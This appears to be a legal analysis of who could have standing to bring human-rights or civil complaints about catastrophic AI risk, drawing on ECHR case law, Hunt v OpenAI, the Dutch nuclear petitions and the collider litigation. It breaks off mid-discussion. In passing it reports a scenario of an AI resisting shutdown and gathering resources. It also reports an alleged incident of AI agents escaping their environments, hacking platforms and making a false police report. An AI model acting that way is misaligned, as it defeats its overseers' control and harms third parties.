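# Who could be a victim of catastrophic AI risk before any harm occurs

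## What the right to life requires and who may complain

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes or enables mass loss of life, because people misuse it or lose control of it. The risk is extinction-level if nobody, or almost nobody, would survive. Human rights treaties already oblige governments to protect life, and some lawyers think this obligation covers such dangers. But human rights courts normally hear people who have already been harmed. A complaint that a government is failing to guard against an AI catastrophe would be of little use unless it came beforehand, and after an extinction-level catastrophe there would be no complainants left. Whether anyone can bring such a complaint depends partly on what states must do to protect life and partly on whom the courts will hear.

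The European Court of Human Rights has detailed rules on what the right to life requires and who may complain. It hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty. The nearest worldwide equivalent to the Convention is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. The Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, monitors compliance with the Covenant and considers complaints from individuals against states that have accepted the procedure.

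### The duty to protect life

Article 2 of the Convention begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law by the Court's registry, the article requires states to protect life by law and, with a few exceptions, not to take it intentionally. States must also investigate possible breaches of either duty. They may not suspend the article in peacetime.

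The duty to protect life is a positive obligation, which means the state must act to protect the right, in addition to its separate duty not to violate it. This is the obligation that matters most for AI, because private companies build most advanced systems and private individuals might misuse them. The Convention directly binds the state but not these companies or individuals. The Court applies the state's positive obligation to any activity, public or private, in which the right to life may be at stake.

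The obligation requires a state to have a regulatory framework, which for a dangerous activity means rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision that match the level of risk. It also sometimes requires preventive operational measures, meaning concrete steps against a particular threat. The leading case on these measures is *Osman v the United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. Under *Osman*, a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual from a third party's criminal acts, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have averted it.

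The Court has limited this duty so that it does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. A state that took appropriate measures does not breach it merely because they failed. Judges must also avoid hindsight and consider what the authorities knew at the time. But a government that never properly examined a danger may still be at fault, because in *Kurt v Austria* (2021) the Court treated assessing the risk as part of the duty itself.

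The state does not always have to have been able to identify the person at risk. The European Court of Human Rights has also recognised a duty to protect society in general in some settings, such as the release of dangerous prisoners and a mass hostage-taking by terrorists. In *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020), the police had not confiscated a gun from a student whose internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to have one, and he went on to kill people at his school. The Court held that the inherent danger of firearms required strict safeguards. These cases are encouraging for anyone who wants to base a complaint on an AI risk to the general public, but in all of them people had died before anyone complained.

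Article 6 of the Covenant forbids the arbitrary deprivation of life, and the Human Rights Committee also reads a positive obligation into it. The Committee words this obligation more broadly than the *Osman* formula. Under General Comment No. 36, its statement of what Article 6 requires, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can breach the article even if nobody dies. The threat need not be imminent, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fullest attempt so far to apply the right to life to extinction-level AI risk.

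### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, start from the fact that experts disagree about whether AI could end human life. Many of those who warn of it claim only that nobody can rule it out, but a loss of control might be permanent. Under the precautionary principle in international law, when an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, a state should not postpone preventive measures just because scientists haven't settled how likely the harm is. The principle began in environmental law, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it has since become a general principle of international law and therefore applies to AI.

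They turn to the right to life because human rights bodies already hear complaints about it, whereas it might be hard to find an international court with the power to apply precaution to AI as a free-standing rule. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but the right to life places a positive obligation on states to protect people. They argue that this obligation applies even if no human directs the AI system that kills, just as the European Court of Human Rights has held that states have a duty to protect people from natural disasters such as mudslides. They add that a state can be responsible for harm abroad that begins on its own territory, citing a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. That would matter if a model built in one country killed people in another.

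The level of proof is the main difficulty. A danger of unknown probability would seldom trigger a positive obligation if every such obligation depended on a real and immediate risk. Druzin and colleagues argue that this threshold suits threats to particular people, and that the law has moved towards precaution for grave threats to society at large. They rely on the Inter-American Court, Strasbourg judgments about dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, and General Comment No. 36, which endorses a precautionary approach. They conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and set up a legal framework to license and supervise its development.

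This support is limited. General Comment No. 36 endorses precaution in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, so applying it to AI requires further argument. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years away but found no breach of the right to life. The Strasbourg cases about the waste site and the reservoir reached the Court only after an explosion and a flood, so they show what the state should have done earlier but do not show that a neighbour could have sued before the harm occurred.

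Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, which permits protective rules but does not require them. Under this reading, a government could defend its AI regulations against a trade complaint, but a citizen could not demand regulations from a government that had none. Other critics reject precaution for AI altogether. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while there is no consensus on its existential risk, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, perhaps the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a fair reply on policy, but it does not settle what a court would hold.

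Even if the duty exists, someone still has to enforce it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the human rights system has yet to address AI as an existential risk, and they see the right to life as "a viable campaigning and litigation option for concerned actors". Their discussion of human rights law does not establish which of these actors a court would accept as applicants.

### Real and imminent risk

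In a complaint of this kind, judges must consider whether the threat to life is grave and close enough to oblige the state to act, and whether this particular applicant may complain about it. These are separate requirements, though they are easy to confuse because the same evidence often bears on both. A reservoir about to burst puts everyone in the valley below in grave danger, but a campaigner in another country who worries on their behalf is not a victim. Conversely, a laboratory technician may be the person most exposed to a microbe that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

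The European Court of Human Rights requires a "real and imminent" risk to life. It explained the phrase in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) (*KlimaSeniorinnen*), in which an association of older women and four of its members challenged Switzerland's climate policy. A risk is real if the threat to life is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminent if the threat is close to the applicant both physically and in time. The Court doubted that a more exact general rule was possible and otherwise left the assessment to the circumstances of each case.

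For climate change it adapted the test a little. Because the damage may be inevitable and irreversible by the time it is close at hand, the Court said that the test could be read as requiring "an element of material and temporal proximity" between the threat and the harm. It then declined to decide whether Switzerland's policy met even this version. Whether the shortcomings were life-threatening enough for Article 2 was "more questionable", it said, and it decided the case under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. (It has since accepted an imminent risk to life for long-term residents of polluted Italian municipalities, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy*, in 2025.)

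Applicants in an AI case could easily make the same point about irreversibility, but they would find it harder to show that the threat is "ascertainable". The Swiss applicants could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and studies counting tens of thousands of premature deaths from heat in Europe. Nobody has comparable figures for deaths from an AI catastrophe, and as Druzin and colleagues concede, experts have not agreed on whether AI poses an extinction-level danger.

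### Direct, indirect and potential victims

Standing is a person's or group's entitlement to have a court hear a complaint. At the European Court of Human Rights, it depends on victim status under Article 34 of the Convention, which requires applicants to claim to be the victim of a violation. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint in the public interest by someone whom the alleged violation does not personally affect. The Court says that it does not apply the victim requirement mechanically and that it interprets the word "victim" in the light of conditions in contemporary society.

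A direct victim is someone whom the state's act or omission has personally and actually affected, even if the state did not target that person. An indirect victim is usually a close relative, such as the widow of a man whom the police failed to protect. The relative must show a "ricochet effect", the Court's term for a violation against one person that damages the rights of another. Neither category is much help to someone who fears an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Such an applicant would normally have to qualify as a potential victim, which is possible in two ways.

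One way is to show that a general law already affects the applicant, even though no official has applied it to her individually. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 34 Potential victims* (2026), another registry summary, gives many examples. In *Klass and Others v Germany* (1978), the surveillance was secret, so the applicants could not prove that the state had tapped their telephones, but the Court still let them challenge the surveillance law. In *Dudgeon v the United Kingdom* (1981), a gay man could challenge a law against homosexual acts without waiting to be prosecuted, because he had to either obey the law or risk prosecution. In *S.A.S. v France* (2014), a woman who wished to wear a full-face veil faced the same choice.

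These applicants all faced a law that was already shaping their lives or might be affecting them without their knowledge. A complaint that a state has failed to regulate AI seems different because it challenges the absence of an adequate law. One could still argue that the omission puts a class of people at risk. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court considered and rejected this basis for complaints about climate change because the class could include "virtually anybody".

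The other way is to show that a violation is going to happen. The Court allows this only in "highly exceptional circumstances", because in principle it examines violations after they have occurred and an application is not a means of preventing them. The applicant must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" of the likelihood that a violation will affect him or her personally, and suspicion or conjecture is not enough.

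*Soering v the United Kingdom* (1989) is the standard example of a successful complaint made before the harm occurred. Britain had ordered the extradition of Mr Soering, a young German, to the United States, where he faced a capital murder charge and, if convicted, years on death row. The Court ruled in his favour before he was extradited, citing the serious and irreparable nature of the suffering he risked. An applicant complaining of catastrophic AI risk would surely quote that passage, since extinction is irreparable too. But Mr Soering could also point to a decision that named him and to a known destination with known prison conditions.

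In *A.M. and Others v Poland* (2023), women of child-bearing age complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a Constitutional Court judgment that had restricted access to abortion. By the Court's account, some said they had conditions that raised the risk of foetal malformation, but they supplied no medical evidence. Some were pregnant, but gave no evidence of an abnormality or a raised risk. Others were planning a pregnancy and described their anguish. The Court found the consequences for each of them too remote and abstract. The legal change was real and the women had an obvious stake in it, but belonging to the affected group and sincerely fearing the consequences was not enough to make any of them a victim.

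### The high-exposure test

Climate change put this case law under strain, because the danger threatens everyone to some degree and some people much more than others. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights responded with a special test for individuals who complain that a state has done too little about it. Under this high-exposure test an applicant must show:

- a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change, so that the level and severity of the consequences of government action or inaction, or of the risk of them, are significant for that person; and
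- a pressing need to be protected as an individual, because reasonable steps to limit the harm are missing or fall short.

An applicant must meet both parts of the test, and the Court called the threshold "especially high". In applying the test, the Court considers local conditions; the applicant's own characteristics and vulnerabilities; the subject and scope of the complaint; how likely and imminent the harm is; how severe and lasting it would be; how it would affect the applicant's life, health or well-being; and whether the risk is local or general. The Court may also consider other factors.

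The four individual applicants were all elderly women. The Court accepted official Swiss and international reports that older people are especially vulnerable to heat, and data linking heatwaves to higher mortality, particularly among older women. But it said that belonging to a vulnerable group does not in itself confer victim status, so each applicant had to prove her own case.

Three of the women submitted medical records and described how hot weather affected them and their existing conditions. The Court agreed that heatwaves had affected their quality of life. But it did not find that any of them had a critical medical condition that heat might aggravate and that neither Switzerland's adaptation measures nor their own reasonable precautions could relieve. The fourth woman made only a general statement. She had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat, and the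 Court found no link between her illness and her complaint. None of the four had shown the exceptional circumstances required for a claim about future risk. The Court declared their complaints inadmissible under both Article 2 and Article 8, but let their association proceed under separate criteria.

The individual applicants failed largely on the second part of the test. Because older women can stay indoors during a heatwave, the Court saw no pressing need to protect them individually. An applicant worried about an AI catastrophe might do better on this point, since it is hard to see what personal precaution would help against a runaway AI system or, for long, against an engineered pandemic. The harder part to prove would then be a high intensity of exposure.

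Commentators disagree about how hard it is for individuals to meet the test. The abstract of *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* describes the judgment as effectively excluding individual victim status. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, calls the test strict and contrasts it with the lower bar for associations. A later climate ruling against an individual, *Fliegenschnee and Others v Austria* (18 November 2025; Pels 2026, *Proving the Obvious*), does little to contradict either view. One applicant was a farmer who said that drought threatened her property. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the Court doubted that the right to property applied and added that she would not have met the victim-status requirement even if it did.

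Mr Müllner, an Austrian whose case was still pending in June 2026, is a better candidate for victim status. He has multiple sclerosis and a related syndrome that makes his symptoms worse in heat. Above 25 degrees Celsius he cannot move about independently and needs an electric wheelchair. Stéphanie Caligara argues in *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that he clearly meets the high-exposure test. If he wins on this point, the test is demanding but passable. It is hard to imagine who could pass it if he fails. The Court may not use the same test for AI, since it wrote the test for climate change. It might instead apply its ordinary rule on future violations, which is hardly easier to satisfy.

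### Complaints about AI so far

As of early December 2026, no human rights court was known to have ruled on a complaint about catastrophic AI risk. The closest complaint before a UN rights body is about the climate. *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that ClientEarth and Leitmotiv object to the effect of OpenAI's emissions strategy on human rights. The Human Rights Council is a political body of states and cannot give a binding judgment.

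Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already warned the Council in September that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, 2026) and called for international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). An applicant could cite the speech to show that the threat deserves to be taken seriously, but it would not help her show that she is a victim.

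On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies in a California state court. Their announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), describes the aim as stopping the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The case does not require a court to decide what a government owes anyone under the right to life, because the defendants are companies and the claim rests on state unfair-competition law.

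A right-to-life complaint would have to describe scenarios roughly like those the plaintiffs fear. In an engineered pandemic, someone uses an AI model to design or produce a pathogen, and the state's alleged fault is that it let a company release the model without adequate safeguards. In an attack on infrastructure, AI disables hospitals, power or water supplies, either by helping human attackers or with little human help. Both scenarios usually involve a human wrongdoer, so *Osman* is the natural starting point, although the authorities could hardly identify the victims in advance. Both would also endanger some people more than others, since some are more vulnerable to infection and a power cut is especially dangerous to a patient on a ventilator.

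Loss of control has no human attacker, and the closest precedents concern the regulation of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues describe a version in which people give a highly capable system a harmless goal, and it gathers resources and resists being switched off because both help it reach that goal. It may then kill people incidentally. There is already some evidence that systems can escape the limits set for them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks independently, escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. It also alleges unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A Strasbourg applicant could use such incidents to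 argue that control can fail. She would still have to connect them to a threat to her own life, and a runaway system does not obviously endanger her more than anyone else.

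## The general public

The most obvious complaint is that AI endangers everyone in the country, including the person complaining. A US federal court considered a very similar claim in 2025, and a UN body had already rejected two mass petitions that made the same kind of argument about nuclear weapons.

### Hunt v OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt is a lawyer and AI safety campaigner in Hawaii. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion article for Scientific American, he describes two years of trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety and adopt the precautionary principle for AI. The bills failed early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI, representing himself.

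Hunt asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He called this a pause and not a permanent ban. He said OpenAI had publicly endorsed these measures, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research, but had not consistently carried them out.

Hunt made five claims against OpenAI, all under state law. In three, he treated its systems as faulty products (defective design, failure to warn and negligent design). The fourth was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The fifth relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii's constitution obliges the state to protect its natural resources. OpenAI responded that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury. It also argued, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii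 lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), that his grievances were policy issues, which a court could not resolve without balancing society's competing interests.

On 17 September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) because Hunt lacked standing. Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has long held that a plaintiff must therefore show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that can be traced to the defendant's conduct, and that the order sought would probably remedy. Hunt's case failed on the first requirement, injury, and the last, redressability.

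The judge first found the harms too speculative. When a plaintiff wants to prevent a future injury, federal courts ask whether it is "certainly impending". Hunt had written that AI "could" disrupt professional jobs, "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and "might" affect defence infrastructure, and the judge quoted these sentences with emphasis on the verbs. The judge found that each harm depended on "a highly attenuated chain of possibilities", and that the economic and social harms were also too vague to count as concrete.

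None of the sentences the judge quoted there is about anyone dying. Hunt had cited AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders warning of extreme risk, but the injuries he described in detail were to jobs, tourism, culture and democracy. A complaint about loss of life would allege a more concrete injury, because death is about as concrete as an injury can be. But it would probably be more speculative, because it is harder to predict that AI will help someone start a pandemic than that it will replace some office workers in Honolulu.

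Federal courts apply the same rule to more ordinary AI risks. In *Thele v Google*, decided in California in July 2026, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail and other services, and that Gemini "could have" learned sensitive facts from their messages. The court held that this was not enough for standing. The law blog Inside Class Actions concludes that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe cannot meet that standard, because the catastrophe has not happened yet.

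Hunt also failed to show that AI threatened him in a "personal and individual way". He described risks to Hawaii as a whole, and the judge found no explanation of why they would affect him differently from other residents. He would have faced this objection even if he had proved that the danger was close. American courts call such a complaint a generalized grievance and refuse to hear it because they do not want to become a forum for moral or political objections.

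Hunt replied that he differed from ordinary residents because he had specialist knowledge of AI safety and a record of campaigning on it. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions which, he said, accept that expertise and long involvement in a public issue can give a person standing. The judge responded that federal courts apply a stricter rule. The judge could find no federal case in which expertise was enough, and cited a 1988 case in which an appeals court had called a litigant's "computer expertise" irrelevant. This seems right in principle, because understanding a danger better than other people do does not put an expert at greater risk from it.

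### When several companies create the same risk

The last ground was redressability. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offered AI systems to the public, and that Hunt had not claimed their safeguards were better. Those companies would continue to operate in Hawaii if the court excluded OpenAI. The judge agreed. OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks, but Hunt had not explained how an order against one company would remove them.

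Any leading developer could make this argument by pointing at the others, so a plaintiff who sued them one at a time might lose every case. Hunt tried to avoid this result by citing *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much regulation would slow global warming. He argued that an order against a major contributor to a problem is a sufficient remedy even if others keep contributing. The judge distinguished the case because Congress had specifically authorised challenges of that type, which relaxed the normal standard, but had not authorised suits like Hunt's.

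The climate analogy is imperfect for another reason. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so every tonne a country does not emit makes the problem slightly smaller, but a single dangerous model might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has an independent 2 percent chance of causing one. The combined risk is about 9.6 percent, and stopping one company reduces it to about 7.8 percent. Arguably a court should count that reduction, but the plaintiff would still face most of the original danger, and more than that if the other four companies sped up to win the fifth's customers.

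Hunt's order would have achieved even less, because it applied only to Hawaii. It might have partly protected local jobs and culture, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from building more capable models in California. Making ChatGPT unavailable in Hawaii would not keep out an engineered virus or a runaway AI system.

The nonprofit organisations that sued in California in November 2026 have partly avoided these problems by suing five leading developers together. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to bar all five from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones as of 12 November 2026, and to prohibit AI systems from directing research into more capable AI. A company outside the lawsuit could still catch up, but no defendant can argue that the other four would create the same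 risk if it alone were stopped. The plaintiffs also chose a state court, where Article III does not apply.

California's unfair-competition statute, however, allows private plaintiffs to sue only if they have lost money or property, which excludes a resident who faces only a risk of death. Hetzscholdt finds much of the evidence about loss of control persuasive, but considers the existential claims speculative and thinks the plaintiffs will struggle to get the injunction.

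### After the dismissal

The judge gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to revise his complaint because he might conceivably describe an injury that was imminent, personal and likely to be remedied. Hunt filed a new version and asked the court for an immediate order against OpenAI. On 9 October the court told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated that the harms were only potential and that excluding it from Hawaii would not cure them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the revised complaint.

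Before Hunt's case, the federal judge Vince Chhabria had dismissed a complaint that dwelt on the risks of AI to humanity, in *Cousart v OpenAI* (2024). He accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns for society, but said that the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge in Hawaii quoted this remark in Hunt's case. *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes how a judge in California also relied on Chhabria's order when she dismissed a similar complaint against Google.

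*Cousart* is weaker authority than the remark suggests. Its claims overlapped with those in the Google case, which concerned social media posts, so it did not cleanly test whether someone may sue to prevent a catastrophe. Chhabria also objected that the plaintiffs had included "policy grievances" unsuitable for a federal court. A plaintiff who kept to a narrow claim about a threat to her life would at least avoid that criticism. *Hunt* is the closer precedent, though a single trial judge decided it and left the plaintiff free to try again.

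### Suing a state instead of a company

Hunt sued a company for selling a dangerous product. A right-to-life complaint to the European Court of Human Rights would instead be against a government, alleging that it had failed to protect the applicant from such products. She would not have to prove that any company had broken the law.

The judge allowed Hunt to revise four of his five claims but rejected the public trust claim for good, because that doctrine concerns the duties of the state and its agencies and Hunt had sued only OpenAI. Of the five, that claim came closest to asserting a positive obligation. MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes Hunt relying on the Nāwahine settlement of 2024, which ended a climate case that young people in Hawaii had brought against the state's transport department. Hunt might have had a better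 public trust argument against the state, although it is not obvious that a duty to conserve land, water and minerals extends to chatbots.

Article III does not apply in the European Court of Human Rights, but Hunt would face most of the same difficulties there. The Court does not require a future violation to be "certainly impending", but it does require "reasonable and convincing evidence", and Hunt's list of things that AI could, may or might do would surely fall short of that.

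It would be at least as serious a problem that nothing distinguishes Hunt from his neighbours. The ban on an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the public, would count against him, as would the high-exposure test if the Court extended it to AI. Expertise would not help, because a specialist who is no more affected than anyone else is still complaining on the public's behalf, though she might be a very good witness in somebody else's case.

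Redressability is the exception, because the Strasbourg court does not separately require that the order sought would probably remedy the applicant's injury. Under *Osman*, it is enough that the authorities failed to take measures that might reasonably have averted the risk. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court held that Switzerland's small share of the world's emissions did not excuse it, since a state cannot escape its own responsibility by pointing to that of other states. Nor must an applicant prove that the harm would have been avoided but for the state's failure. The applicant need only show that the state failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

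A government can also impose the same rules on every developer that operates in its territory, which the court in Hawaii could not do in a case against one company. This would still leave the problem of rival countries. France could require safety tests for all models on the French market, but not for a model that someone runs in another country. A government would certainly raise this in its defence. After *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the argument would concern how much the state could reasonably do, and should not prevent the Court from hearing the complaint.

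### The petitions against nuclear weapons

The closest decisions about a danger to everyone in a country come from the UN Human Rights Committee. In 1984 the Netherlands agreed to accept 48 American nuclear cruise missiles if arms control talks failed. Workers prepared a base near Woensdrecht from 1986 to November 1987. A month later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on these weapons, and the missiles never arrived.

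By then about 20,000 people had joined a lawsuit against the Dutch government. The case report *Stichting Verbiedt de Kruisraketten (SVK) and Others* (2021) records that one of their claims was that the deployment endangered the lives of Dutch citizens. The courts had to consider whether an increased risk of nuclear accident or war was relevant. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in 1989. Then 6,588 of them complained to the UN Human Rights Committee under Article 6 of the Covenant, the right to life, and the Committee decided their case in *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993).

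The petitioners argued that a missile base is a target for any enemy, so the government had put their lives at risk by preparing one. Using figures from the World Health Organization and the US Army, they said the fallout from one missile would kill everyone in an area of 90 square kilometres. They relied on *Soering*, in which the European Court had accepted that a state can violate a person's rights by exposing him to a real risk. They could also quote the Committee, which in 1984 had called nuclear weapons one of "the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today".

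The government said that the petition was an *actio popularis*. The Committee disagreed, holding that any number of people may complain together as long as each of them is a victim, but it found that none of them was. A victim had to show that the state had already harmed her enjoyment of the right, or that such harm was imminent, and the violation had to be "specific to each of them". Neither the preparations at Woensdrecht nor the other nuclear weapons in the Netherlands met this test. The Committee also said that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate about matters such as disarmament.

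The Committee barely explained how it had reached this conclusion. The missiles had never come, which might have been enough to settle that part of the case, but the petitioners had also complained about nuclear weapons already in the country. Their lawyer had offered statements from them about how the deployment affected them individually. The Committee did not discuss these statements or consider whether people living beside the base were in a different position from people at the other end of the country. It might have had to address that question if only the residents of Woensdrecht had petitioned.

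A second group tried a different argument in *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee about the government's legal position that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. The petitioners (2,084 people, by the Committee's count) said that this position put many lives at risk, including their own. They argued that the state had a positive obligation to protect them and that imminence should mean something different for nuclear weapons. An applicant would argue much the same about AI, because if she has to wait until the catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late for any court to help.

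The Committee did not take up the argument. It applied the same test as in 1993 and found that the petitioners had not shown a violation, or the imminent prospect of one, that was specific to each of them. The Dutch Supreme Court had already dismissed their case in 2001 because there was no realistic threat that the weapons would be used. The European Court of Human Rights had also rejected their application, in 2002, because it disclosed no appearance of a violation. That is not quite a finding that they were not victims, but it gives others little reason to bring a similar application.

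These decisions count against a member of the public who fears AI. Nobody doubted that nuclear weapons existed or could kill millions of people, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster. The Dutch government had also taken active steps towards the danger, whereas a complaint about AI would usually concern a government's inaction. One difference favours the AI applicant. A nuclear attack normally requires a government's decision, and governments maintain that their weapons make such an attack less likely. An AI system might escape control without anyone deciding that it should, and no government claims that this possibility keeps its citizens safe.

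The Committee's later General Comment No. 36 helps clarify what a state must do, but the requirement to be a victim comes from the Optional Protocol, the separate treaty that allows individuals to complain. The Dutch peace organisation PAX cited the General Comment in a submission to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records, and called on the Netherlands to remove all nuclear weapons from its territory. An organisation worried about AI could make a similar submission without finding a victim, but it would get recommendations at best, not a ruling.

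### The best complaint a member of the public could make

Imagine a healthy teacher in a European country with weak AI laws. She has no special connection with AI, and wants to avoid the mistakes that Hunt and the Dutch petitioners made. Her complaint to the European Court might go as follows:

1. She complains against her own government, after losing in the national courts, which the Convention requires her to try first.
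2. She says that AI threatens her life, and leaves out jobs, culture and elections.
3. She identifies a particular failure. For example, the government lets companies release highly capable models without an independent test of whether they would help someone make a pathogen, and no authority can withdraw a model that would.
4. She shows that the government knew, or should have known, about the danger.
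5. She proposes measures that are within the government's power, such as compulsory testing and licences for every company on the national market.
6. She claims to be a victim of the government's failure.

The first three steps depend mainly on careful drafting. For the fourth, she could cite the 2023 statement in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and many other technology leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. She could also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, according to Hetzscholdt, so she would not have to rely on a campaigner's prediction. The government might still persuade the Court that this evidence does not prove a real and imminent risk to life, but she would have a serious argument. The fifth step avoids the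 redressability problem in *Hunt* because her proposed rules would apply to both OpenAI and its competitors.

A healthy teacher's complaint fails at the sixth step. If she claims to belong to a class that the lack of regulation puts at risk, that class is the whole population, which is too wide after *KlimaSeniorinnen*. If she claims that a future violation will affect her, she has no evidence about herself, because she is no more likely than her colleagues to catch an engineered virus or to be near a power station when it fails.

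Recruiting thousands of fellow applicants, as the Dutch petitioners did, would not help her. Neither would describing her fear, however sincere and well informed, as women did in *A.M. and Others v Poland*.

A member of the general public would have a somewhat better argument if she limited her complaint to extinction-level risk. In most cases about future harm, the Court has to ask both whether the harm will happen and whether it will reach this applicant. An engineered pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would probably spare her, but a catastrophe that left almost no survivors would almost certainly kill her, which would largely settle the second question. She could accurately say that she was complaining about her own death and not about the public interest. The Court could reply that everyone else in the country could say the same, and under its present case law that reply would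 probably defeat her complaint.

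## The Large Hadron Collider cases and the evidence a claimant would need

The teacher's complaint fails because a danger to everyone does not single her out. People who believed that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth had the same difficulty when they went to court in Strasbourg, Hawaii and Germany from 2008 onwards, and none of them stopped the machine. But none of the courts that gave reasons rejected a claim on the ground that too many other people were in danger. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which gave the fullest reasons, wanted a coherent account of why the danger existed. A claimant worried about AI could give such an account more easily than the collider's opponents could.

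The Large Hadron Collider belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. It accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel on the French-Swiss border and makes them collide, so that physicists can study the resulting particles. Under some theories of gravity, the collisions might also produce microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one would settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow it. They also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

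According to Stephen Hawking's theory, such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Nobody had observed this evaporation, but physicists also pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. The comparison was incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to trap the fast black holes too. CERN's safety group drew on this work in 2008 when it found "no basis for any concerns" about what the collider might produce.

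### The Strasbourg application

On 26 August 2008, about two weeks before CERN planned to start the collider, a group of physicists, professors and students, largely from Germany and Austria, applied to the European Court of Human Rights. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article on the litigation, gives the case title as *Goritschnig v Austria*. Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights* describes it as a suit against CERN, but the Court hears complaints only against states.

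The applicants asked for interim measures, which are urgent orders the Court can make while considering a case, normally to prevent imminent and irreparable harm. Three days later the Court refused in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. It still had to decide whether the experiment violated the right to life, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*, a point that the group's spokesman, Markus Goritschnig, stressed in Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*. In October, readers commenting on Cuniberti's *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (2008) still described the case as pending.

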